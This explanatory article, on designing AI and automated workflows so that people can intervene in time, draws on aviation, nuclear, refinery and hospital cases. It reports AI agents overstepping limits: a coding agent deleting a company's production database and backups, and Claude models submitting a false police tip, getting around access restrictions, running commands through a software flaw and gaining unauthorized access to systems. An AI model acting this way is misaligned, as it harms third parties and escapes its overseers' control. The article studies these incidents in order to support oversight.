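# Designing AI workflows so that people can intervene before harm occurs

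## What it takes for a person to intervene in time

Human intervention in an automated system means that a person stops, corrects or takes over something a machine is doing. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the output of many AI systems now leads directly to action, such as sending a drug order to the pharmacy or deleting a database. A person can then prevent harm only by noticing the mistake, understanding it and acting before the effect becomes irreversible. Whether anyone can do that depends a good deal on the workflow, meaning the steps between the machine's output and its effect, and on who sees what at each step. Designers of aircraft and industrial plants have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, and much of what is known about it comes from fields older than modern AI.

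### From a wrong number to a death

The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits American hospitals, describes the case of a woman with lifelong diabetes who was hospitalized with a blood clot in her dialysis port. Her doctor dictated a discharge summary, and the transcription gave her insulin dose as 80 units instead of 8. When she was being moved to a rehabilitation hospital, the nurse passing on her details used a copy of the dictated summary instead of the documents meant for that purpose, a medication reconciliation record and a transfer order. The rehabilitation hospital gave her the wrong dose. She suffered brain damage, her heart and breathing stopped, and she died.

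The error came from speech recognition and an editing service abroad, which are very different from a modern language model, but an error in an AI-drafted order would reach the patient by much the same route. People could have prevented the harm at several points, though each chance was worse than the one before. The doctor could have read the summary before it went out, and the nurse could have compared it with the transfer order. At the rehabilitation hospital, the person who checked the order or the one who gave the injection could have asked why the dose was so high. Even after the injection, sugar could have counteracted the insulin if the patient had received it soon enough.

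AI systems now draft medical orders. Oracle (2026) announced in February that its clinical software listens to the appointment and drafts prescriptions and test orders, which the physician reviews and approves. Epic, another large supplier of hospital record systems, has a feature that queues orders based on the conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes another product, which can send each suggested order to the record system. The record system matches the suggestion to its available orders, and the clinician completes the order.

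If the clinician's review fails, a later check may still work. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* describes a doctor who dictated a drug order and picked procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, from a list of possible matches. He had meant to order prochlorperazine, which treats nausea. The pharmacist did not know that the hospital let doctors order drugs by voice, but saw that the patient had no history of cancer and telephoned, and the doctor cancelled the order.

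### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a machine acts and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. The idea goes back to the work of Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied it to undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, which an operator directs from the surface.

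The reference article *Supervisory control* quotes Sheridan's strict definition, in which the operator is "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer". The computer runs a closed-loop control process, meaning that it measures some variable and adjusts its action without waiting for a person. The operator does not control the process directly and learns about it largely through the computer.

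A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Intervening comes after monitoring and diagnosing, so a supervisor who has not been monitoring, or who cannot diagnose what the screen shows, has very little information for deciding how to intervene.

### Approval, veto and review afterwards

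Sheridan also drew up a scale of ten levels, from a person who does everything to a machine that does everything and ignores its supervisor. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce it. The middle of the scale is where most of the design choices in this field lie:

- At level five the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. This is an approval design: without a yes, nothing happens.
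- At level six the supervisor has a limited time to object before the machine goes ahead. This is a veto design.
- At levels seven to nine the machine acts and the supervisor hears of it afterwards, always, on request, or only if the machine's own program so determines. Here the person reviews after the fact and can at best undo the action or prevent the next one.

In practice, these designs differ in what happens when the person does nothing, whether because they are busy, out of the room, or didn't see the message. An action that needs approval is delayed, while one that the person can only veto goes ahead. Neither default is safe in every case. Waiting does no harm when the unanswered request is to delete files, but it does when the request is to restart a ventilator.

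Aviation research has its own terms for these two designs. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines for NASA, calls the approval design "management by consent". The automation works by itself towards goals the pilot has set, but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example is the Airbus A320, which does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. He warned that the consent must be informed and must not become "perfunctory". Under "management by exception", the automation performs every action the mission requires unless the pilot objects. This is looser than Sheridan's level six, because the pilot can object at any time, with no countdown. Billings also described a more cautious choice by the manufacturer of the MD-11 airliner, which did not fully automate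 any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission.

Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked whatever departed from the average. In an automated system, the computer takes the assistant's place, and the supervisor depends on what it flags. Dekker and Woods distinguish between anomalies and exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from what is normal in a process, such as two aircraft on converging courses. An exception is a judgment that whoever is in charge of the situation is not handling it well, for example because the two crews have seen each other and are still not turning. They think a computer can detect the converging courses by comparing a number with a threshold, but has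 much more trouble judging whether the crews are handling the situation well, which is what a supervisor needs to know to decide whether to step in.

### The conditions for a real chance

An approval button or a veto window gives a person a formal role, but the person may still be unable to use it. Several authors have tried to list what effective intervention takes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions: there must be an action that averts the risk (causal power), and the overseer must know that the risk is imminent and which action would help (epistemic access), be in control of their own conduct (self-control), and want to avert the risk (fitting intentions). For a workflow designer, six practical requirements are more useful: a signal, information, time, a working control, authority and a safe state to stop in.

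To intervene in time, a person must receive a signal and notice it. The doctor in the insulin case received no signal, because nothing marked the wrong figure as unusual. Under a veto design, missing a signal counts as agreeing.

The person then needs enough information to judge what the signal means. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on steel plants that had just introduced automatic process control. The supervisors could see little of the process. They did not know how a manual correction would interfere with whatever the automation was already doing to compensate, so they often let disturbances grow.

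To intervene in time, a person must be able to notice, diagnose, decide and act between the first sign of trouble and the point when the harm can no longer be prevented. Gathering information uses up some of that time. A supervisor who waits for better evidence will judge more accurately, but the situation may meanwhile worsen or it may become too late to act.

A control must also do what the person expects. Billings mentions two flights on which pilots shut off fuel to both engines shortly after takeoff, believing they were operating the electronic engine controllers. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, asks for an interface that shows the relevant part of the process, presents the possible steps, and lets a person start, end and sometimes revise an intervention quickly. With software, even a stop button can be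 ambiguous. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, point out that when a user interrupts a system, it may abort at once or finish the step it is on, and that someone has to decide what happens to actions already under way.

A person's authority to intervene depends on both access rights and engineering. An A320 pilot cannot exceed certain limits on bank and pitch without switching off parts of the flight control computers or flying below the values at which the protection cuts out, whereas an MD-11 pilot can override comparable protection by applying more force to the controls. Billings warned that hard limits like the A320's put the designer in ultimate command. Even when a person has formal authority, intervening may lose money or damage reputations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts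 these consequences and the overseer's willingness to act among the factors that determine whether an intervention happens.

Finally, the system needs a safe state in which to stop. Herrmann's example is a car that parks itself. The driver sees a group of small children coming, stops the car, and lets it continue once they have passed. Stopping is safe there, but in other settings just stopping is dangerous, and the automation needs a fallback state that it enters when it fails or someone stops it.

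If even one requirement is missing, the person's role is only nominal. In 2013 Brooke Levitt, a nurse in San Francisco, had 39 antibiotic pills in front of her for a 16-year-old boy who had come in for a colonoscopy. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) recounts that the number seemed large to her, but she decided not to ask the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system showed that 39 was the intended dose. UCSF (2015), the university that runs the hospital, later acknowledged that the right dose was one. Levitt had noticed the problem, had time to act and could have held the pills back, probably with little harm. But she had no independent information, because the scanner only checked the pills against the order, which contained the error.

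### Three fields and a newcomer

Much of the research on how people intervene in automation comes from aviation, but a good deal also comes from anesthesia, industrial control rooms and clinical order entry.

During general anesthesia, a ventilator breathes for the patient and pumps deliver drugs at a set rate. Some systems use closed-loop control, adjusting the dose in response to a measured signal such as the brain's electrical activity. The anesthesiologist sets the targets, watches the patient and the monitors, and takes over by hand when something goes wrong. A patient whose oxygen supply fails may suffer brain damage within minutes, which leaves little time to intervene. Conditions are otherwise fairly good because the anesthesiologist is in the room, usually has one patient, and has trained for this task. However, the anesthesiologist can't simply switch everything off, because an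 anesthetized patient may not be able to breathe unaided.

In a refinery or nuclear power station, automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at target values called setpoints. Operators used to change the setpoints by hand. Nimmo, in *What is a supervisory system?*, recalls that on polymer lines they often overcorrected and caused new disturbances, and that early computers took over the adjustment. Operators now monitor the plant from a control room through screens and alarms. They look for the cause when several readings drift together, and intervene by changing a setpoint, running a piece of equipment manually or shutting a unit down. A tank may take hours to overflow, but a runaway reaction can develop faster than any operator can respond, so plants also have protective systems that shut equipment down automatically.

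Clinical order entry is the hospital software clinicians use to order drugs and tests. It checks and forwards orders automatically, and it can warn clinicians or block an order. In some hospitals, machines also do much of the physical work. UCSF (2011) described a new pharmacy in which robots pick and package single doses and put a patient's pills for twelve hours on one barcoded ring. People are still involved when an order passes from one stage to the next. The doctor signs the order. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Robert Wachter's book *The Digital Doctor*, explains that at UCSF a pharmacist must then approve each order on the children's service before it can reach a nurse. The nurse scans and gives the drug. Minutes or hours may pass between signature and dose, so people in this field often have more time to intervene than those in the other two. However, they make many separate decisions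 about different patients, and none of them follows an order from beginning to end.

AI agents are a newer kind of automated system. They use AI to carry out a task through a series of actions with software tools, and Feng and colleagues define them as acting "under limited direct supervision". Unlike a ventilator, which repeats one function in front of the person responsible for it, an agent may in a single task read files, change code, send messages and issue commands to a server in another company's data center. These actions differ in their risks and in how easily they can be reversed. Meanwhile, the agent's supervisor may be working on something else, which is much of the reason for having an agent. Herrmann argues that people with many automated processes around them have neither the capacity nor the time to control each one continuously, so intervention has to be occasional, and a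 system that needs routine correction would be better reconfigured or replaced.

Even people who intervene only occasionally need an opportunity to do so. In April 2026, an AI agent working on a routine task for PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, deleted the firm's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the AI model, because the hosting provider's interface let a single command erase the data and its backups without requiring confirmation.

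## Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to notice a problem, understand it and stop it. Most workflows are less clear-cut because people may have two minutes or two hours, and a designer who wants to rely on them has to find out whether that is enough. Nuclear regulators have studied this question in unusual detail because some power stations rely on a person's actions in place of a fireproof wall.

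### When a person replaces a wall

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backups. US rules from 1980 therefore require plants to keep a single fire from damaging both, for example with a barrier that can withstand three hours of burning. In the early 1990s a common barrier material turned out to fail sooner than it should. Some plants made up for this, often without the regulator's approval, by planning to have operators work valves and breakers by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) is a guide for the officials who judge such plans.

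The guide calls an action feasible if people can complete it within the time available. To be reliable, the action must also be repeatable, meaning that different crews can complete it in time, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

Both tests compare the time available with the time required, which has four parts:

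time required = detection + diagnosis + decision + execution

As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it, executing an action such as turning a valve includes fetching the tools and instructions, walking to the right place, and checking afterwards that the action has worked.

### Time available: the physics of the plant

Plant staff begin with the time available, because it determines how thorough the rest of the analysis must be. A short justification is enough if the action is simple and there are hours to do it. If there are only tens of minutes and several operators have to coordinate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects much more rigor, and accepts that this kind of analysis may sometimes be unable to justify relying on people at all.

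Engineers calculate how long the reactor can stay within safe conditions without the action. They have to allow for fires that spread quickly, detectors that respond slowly, and flammable material left near an important cable. They can assume that the fire disables everything in the room at once and that the alarm comes late, or they can model the fire more realistically and account for each uncertainty.

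For each action, analysts have to look for the moment of failure that leaves the crew the least time, which is not always the earliest. For example, a backup diesel generator that loses its cooling water while running under load may fail within three minutes. If the water fails earlier, before anyone needs the generator, operators can leave it off and save it for later.

### Time required: a timed demonstration

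To find the time required, the plant has a crew carry out the action and times it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants an established crew picked at random, not one chosen because it has just been trained. Control room staff see the signs of a fire on the training simulator, find the right procedure and call the people they need. Those people start from wherever they usually work, which may be the far side of the plant. Tools stay in their normal places. The operators wear breathing apparatus if a real fire would require it, and talk to each other through the masks if they would have to in a real fire. If the plant's valve wheels tend to be stiff, the exercise has to allow for that.

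If a crew takes too long in the demonstration, the action is not feasible as planned. The plant can then store the tools beside the valve, choose a different route or divide the work among more people, and try again. If the crew still can't meet the limit, the plant has to go back to physical protection such as barriers and sprinklers. One success is not enough for complicated actions, so crews repeat the demonstration periodically during their drills.

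### The margin

Even a careful demonstration is easier than a fire. There is no smoke, no water on the floor and no hose across the corridor, and while the reactor is running the operators may only be able to describe how they would turn a valve. Another crew may be physically weaker, work together less well or be more afraid of the fire. People also make slips, and need time to notice and correct them. The plant therefore has to show that there is time to spare, which can be expressed as a share of the time required:

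margin = (time available − time required) / time required

The size of the margin is a matter of judgment. In 2004, after a search found no data that would settle the question, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission brought together six specialists in fields such as fire risk, plant operation and human factors. They went through several imaginary fires step by step. In one, two operators protect a cooling system by pulling breakers and closing a valve, and the panel was asked to assume that this had taken 24 minutes in a demonstration. The experts estimated that it would take between 1.25 times and about twice as long in a real fire. One of them allowed 14 minutes for closing the valve, which had taken four minutes in the assumed demonstration.

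The panel decided that the time available should be at least twice the time needed. If a crew needs 15 minutes in the demonstration, the plant should have at least 30. The commission had considered putting a margin into its regulations but gave up the project, and the 2007 guide warns against treating the factor of two as a rule. The factor is based on six people's opinions about fires in nuclear plants, so there is little reason to use the same number in a hospital or a software company. The panel's method is more useful elsewhere, since any designer can go through a response step by step and ask what might slow each step.

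### From a margin to a chance of success

The probability that someone will act in time depends on how much response times vary as well as on the margin. Suppose that an automated process causes harm 120 seconds after the first sign of trouble, and that the median response takes 110 seconds. All numbers in this example are assumptions. The margin is (120 − 110) / 110, or about 9%. The action is feasible, but a designer who looked only at the median might overestimate the chance that the person will act in time.

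Response times typically have a long tail, because a few people take far longer than the rest while nobody can take less than no time at all. A lognormal distribution has this shape. In it, the logarithms of the times follow the usual bell curve, and the parameter sigma (σ) measures how widely they spread. With a sigma of 0.4, about two-thirds of responses take between 74 and 164 seconds. The chance of success is

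P(success) = Φ(ln(time available / median time required) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a certain value. Here ln(120/110) / 0.4 is about 0.22, and Φ(0.22) is about 0.59. The person therefore succeeds in about 59% of cases. For a 90% chance, the value inside Φ has to be 1.28, and the time available has to be 110 × e^(1.28 × 0.4), or about 184 seconds.

| Time available (assumed) | Margin over the median | Chance of acting in time |
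|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 9% | 59% |
| 150 seconds | 36% | 78% |
| 184 seconds | 67% | 90% |
| 220 seconds | 100% | 96% |
| 279 seconds | 154% | 99% |

The expert panel's factor of two would give a 96% chance of responding in time here, but that figure depends on the assumed spread. If sigma were 0.8, the same 220 seconds would give about 81%. The average response time alone can't distinguish these cases, so a designer needs to run enough trials to see how slow the slow responses are.

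Shortening the response can help more than delaying the harm by the same amount. Delaying the harm by 30 seconds, from 120 to 150, raises the chance of success from 59% to 78%. Cutting 30 seconds from the median response instead, for example with a clearer alarm, raises it to about 84% if sigma stays the same. The chance depends on the ratio of the time available to the median response time, and when the two are nearly equal, a shorter response increases that ratio more than an equally large delay does.

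### Counting an alarm response as a safety function

Companies that run chemical plants and oil platforms also have to decide how much protection a person's response provides. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that a company relies on to prevent a major accident or limit its effects. It treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one safety function, which fails if any of them fails.

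The requirements for an alarm response depend on how much risk the company wants it to remove. A response that reduces the risk by a factor of up to 10 is a "low integrity" function, which may fail in one case out of ten or more often. If the company claims a factor above 10, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system and must meet the engineering standard for such systems. At either level, the alarm needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one.

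In the 120-second example, the person fails in about 41% of cases, so their response can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4. With 184 seconds the factor is 10, but only if the sensor, the alarm and the valve never fail. Claiming a larger reduction requires a faster response, more time or an automatic protective system. HSE leaves it to specialists to decide how reliable an operator should be assumed to be, and warns that techniques for estimating human reliability are prone to user error.

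### Fixed minimum times

When nobody has good data on response times, a regulator can set a minimum period during which a design must not depend on people to act. For years many nuclear engineers followed a "ten-minute rule", which required the plant to get through the first ten minutes of an accident without operator action. *Safety Related Operator Action*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study by Bott and Haas, found no written basis for the rule and noted that engineers often used other periods.

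In 1973 the American Nuclear Society began work on the standard that became ANSI/ANS-58.8. A 1976 trial-use draft gave operators at least 10 minutes for milder, more frequent accidents and 20 minutes for more serious ones. They were to use this time to get over the initial stress, diagnose the event, plan their response and check that the automatic systems had worked. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, had wanted more automation and suggested margins as long as an hour.

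The draft required designers to work backwards from the point of harm. Suppose that a reactor would exceed a limit 25 minutes after the alarm, that the operator needs four minutes to start the pumps, and that the cooling water then takes three minutes to have an effect. The operator must begin by minute 18. That satisfies the ten-minute minimum for a mild accident but not the 20-minute minimum for a serious one. For the serious accident, the designer would have to automate the pumps or change the plant to allow more time.

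Bott and Haas report that the people drafting the standard knew the available data could not justify their numbers, but felt that designers urgently needed a consistent basis. The 1994 revision deliberately sets longer times than operators should need in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered using the standard to set a time margin for fires, but found the data behind it too limited and its times probably too cautious for most of the actions involved. A fixed minimum can therefore force a plant to automate something that people could have handled, but it also prevents designers from making a design pass by assuming that operators will be very quick.

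### Assumed response times and the Boeing 737 MAX

People tend to underestimate how long a response takes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mentions an extreme case in which a plant estimated that starting and controlling a set of pumps and valves would take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. It also cites a handbook on human reliability that advises readers to expect actual times to be about twice as long as estimates.

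A similar assumption contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could have stopped it by cutting off the electric motor that moved the tail surface. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognize such a movement and counter it immediately.

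The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had simulated an unintended MCAS activation with pilots, but had reproduced only the tail surface's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. On the real flights, the false reading also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with these warnings. Neither crew responded as Boeing had assumed. Nor did the crew that had flown the first aircraft the day before with the same fault and landed safely.

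Boeing's test thus left out much of what slowed the diagnosis. Several alerts at once can delay people in other settings too, as an alarm flood did at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require Boeing to consider every alert that might accompany such a failure. It also asked for better ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond.

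In 2020, the US House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had once needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, whereas federal guidance assumed four. Such a difference can reverse the result of a safety analysis. If a design left a pilot eight seconds to respond, that would be twice the assumed four seconds but 20% less than a measured ten.

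### When detection takes most of the time

The 737 MAX pilots knew within seconds that something was wrong, but lost their time diagnosing it. In other systems, the trouble gives no obvious sign. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that operators may well miss a valve closing if no alarm sounds and the only sign is a change in which indicator light is on. It recommends sending someone to watch the equipment or writing frequent checks into the operators' procedure. For fires, it counts the time available only from the first indication, when the fire may already have been growing for a while. Designers of systems without a dependable alarm would do better to count from when the harmful action begins.

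AI agents can do something wrong without anyone noticing for weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. In others it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

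One of the forms went to the police. On July 18, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating it might have information about one of the killings. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

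The 81 days include both discovering the tip and reporting it. A person who had seen the form before the model sent it could have recognized the mistake and stopped the submission in moments, so diagnosis, decision and execution would have added very little to the time required. Faster decisions or a better stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew about the tip. Once the model had sent the form, a person could at most have warned the police before they spent time on it, and only after finding the tip.

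Finding such an action afterwards can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done, and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August and then found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for more than half a year. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

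## Alarms that reach the person early enough

Nobody knew about the false police tip because nothing had drawn attention to it. An alarm could fix this by detecting the problem for the person, leaving them more time to diagnose it, decide and act. But an alarm only saves time if the person notices and believes it, and both become harder as the number of alarms grows.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the units linked to the cracking plant but kept the catalytic cracker itself running. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarizes what followed. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system indicated that it was open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel until it was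 full, and the liquid could then escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas away to be burned. The liquid overwhelmed the flare drum, a vessel meant to catch liquid before it reaches the flare, and the drum's outlet pipe failed. About five hours after the trouble began, about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapor escaped, met an ignition source some 110 meters away and exploded.

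According to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and understand, two people sharing the work equally would have needed about 23 minutes. The priorities were little help in choosing which alarms to read, because 87% of those configured in the system were high priority.

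The most important alarm, for a high liquid level in the flare drum, sounded about 25 minutes before the explosion, but HSE found no evidence that anyone saw it. By the standards of the previous section, that was enough time to intervene, since shutting down the unit would have stopped the flow of liquid. HSE concluded that the staff should have shut it down anyway.

HSE also criticized the control room's screens, which gave no overview of the process. An alarm shows that one measurement has crossed a limit. To find out why, the operators had to go through separate screens, and the valve position reading they relied on was wrong. A display that compared the flow of liquid into the vessel with the flow out would have exposed the contradiction, because plenty was entering and none was leaving. The 1997 report recommended overview displays that include such balances where appropriate. Fewer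 alarms would have made the flare drum warning easier to see, but the operators would still have needed a way to trace the liquid back to the closed valve.

### Deciding what deserves an alarm

Older control rooms had fewer alarms partly because each alarm was expensive to add. *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by the control-system maker ABB, explains that until the 1970s an alarm took up space on a physical panel and someone had to justify the engineering work. Operators could also see the whole panel at once and recognize familiar patterns. In modern software, an engineer can add an alarm with a click, and operators see only part of the process at a time.

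The main remedy is to use alarms only when the operator needs to act. Under the international standard IEC 62682, an alarm indicates a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A message that a pump has stopped as planned does not meet this definition and belongs in a log. HSE adds that each alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

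Those two demands can conflict with the aim of having few alarms. Suppose a tank fills by 1% a minute and the operator needs ten minutes to stop it overflowing. To leave twice that time, or twenty minutes, the alarm has to sound at 80%. If the level often reaches 85% in normal operation, the alarm will sound regularly when nothing is wrong. An alarm at 95% would be far more believable but would leave only five minutes. No setting both leaves twenty minutes and avoids frequent false alarms, so the designer has to find a faster response, give the tank more spare capacity or install an automatic cutoff.

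IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) describes how existing chemical plants review their alarms, a process called rationalization. The company first writes down its rules for what counts as an alarm, who is responsible and how to set priorities. A team from several disciplines then examines each alarm against these rules and records the reason for keeping, changing or deleting it. Operators should take part, since they know which alarms they ignore.

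The team also gives each alarm a priority, based on how serious the consequences would be and how quickly the operator must respond. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At Milford Haven, 87% had high priority. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a full review of such a system rather than repairing it one alarm at a time.

Where the priorities are reasonable, a company can begin with the few alarms that sound most often. Some "chatter", going off repeatedly because a measurement hovers around its limit. Engineers can stop this with a deadband, so that an alarm that starts at a pressure of 10 bar, for example, clears only when the pressure has fallen to 9.8. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time before it returns automatically. Before changing anything, the team can replay the past month's alarms with the proposed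 settings and count how many would still have sounded.

ABB reports that a project to reduce alarms at an Egyptian gas plant cut them from 400 in ten minutes to eight, and cut unplanned stops from 25 a year to six. ABB sells these projects, and other changes at the plant may have contributed. Eight alarms in ten minutes is still several times what the standards recommend for normal operation.

### Limits on alarm rates

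Three documents set most of the targets. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association with no mandatory requirements. The figures below come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, the first edition of IEC 62682 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191, as the IChemE Safety Centre and ABB report them.

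| Measure | Target | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes per operator | All three |
| Peak rate during an upset | No more than about 10 alarms in 10 minutes | All three |
| Time spent in alarm floods | Less than 1% | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
| The same | Fewer than 10 | EEMUA 191 |

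The IChemE Safety Centre assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process begin to recover, so the normal rate is about one alarm every ten minutes. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. At exactly ten alarms in ten minutes, which doesn't yet count as a flood, the operator has one minute for each alarm instead of the ten that a full response is assumed to take.

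EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition, classes alarm systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust. According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), the new edition also updates the terminology to match the latest standards and adds material on remote sites. It summarises accidents including Milford Haven and a much more recent one at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio.

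That accident happened on September 20, 2022. Several units were having problems, and vessels began to overfill. Two employees released naphtha, a flammable liquid, from a vessel onto the ground. The vapor caught fire and killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The control room operators had been in an alarm flood of 3,712 alarms over nearly 12 hours. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* concludes that the excessive alarms contributed to delays and errors in dealing with the overflow.

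A twelve-hour flood can still meet the usual target of 1% of time in flood, depending on the period measured. It takes up about 1.7% of a 30-day month, which is not far above the target, but only about 0.14% of a year with no other floods. The CSB therefore asked the International Society of Automation to set targets for single floods. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, these should cover the number of floods and the duration, alarm count and peak rate of each. The CSB also records that the refinery's new owner now measures floods daily and monthly, and reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

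### How long anesthesiologists take to notice

An anesthesiologist has one patient and stands next to the monitor, so an alarm flood like Milford Haven's is less likely, but a changed number on the screen can still go unnoticed for some time. In Loeb (1993), *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays*, eight trainee anesthesiologists worked through 60 real operations while a simulated value on the monitor occasionally became abnormal. Across 439 such events, the average response took 61 seconds, with an equally large standard deviation. The trainees missed 16% of the abnormal values, although each stayed on the screen for five minutes.

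The trainees noticed only about 47% of all abnormal values within the first minute. They took less than a minute to notice 56% of the values they did detect. They were slower and missed more while putting the patient to sleep, when they had the most to do.

Loeb later acknowledged a weakness in the test. The simulated number had no bearing on the patient, so the trainees had little clinical reason to watch it. *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies* (Loeb, 1995) describes a follow-up in which ten trainees watched either a meaningless number or the patient's systolic blood pressure for an impossible reading of 444. Response times correlated with how much the trainees looked at the monitor when the number was meaningless, and with how heavy they felt their workload was when it was blood pressure. The 61 seconds may therefore overstate the response time for a vital sign that everyone watches,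 but the follow-up still supports the link between workload and slower responses.

Looking at the monitor more often might not solve the problem. In another study, Loeb found that trainees usually looked at the display several times before they detected the abnormal value. *At-a-Glance Monitoring* (2010) reports covert observations of anesthesiologists, who looked at the patient monitor only 5% of the time, in glances of one to two seconds, or roughly one glance every 20 to 40 seconds. Someone who glances that often will probably see a changed number within a minute, but may not notice the change during a short look to check a different value.

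An alarm can interrupt a person who is busy with something else, and it can also warn that monitoring has lapsed. During many operations a cuff measures blood pressure every few minutes, and a missed measurement can leave the anesthesiologist looking at an outdated reading. *Automated alerts and intraoperative noninvasive blood pressure monitoring gaps*, published in June 2026, compared cases before and after a hospital introduced an alert for overdue readings. Gaps of ten minutes or more became less common, though some still occurred. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but this alert has an advantage over most because a missing reading is easy to detect and the response is obvious.

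### The share of alarms that lead to action

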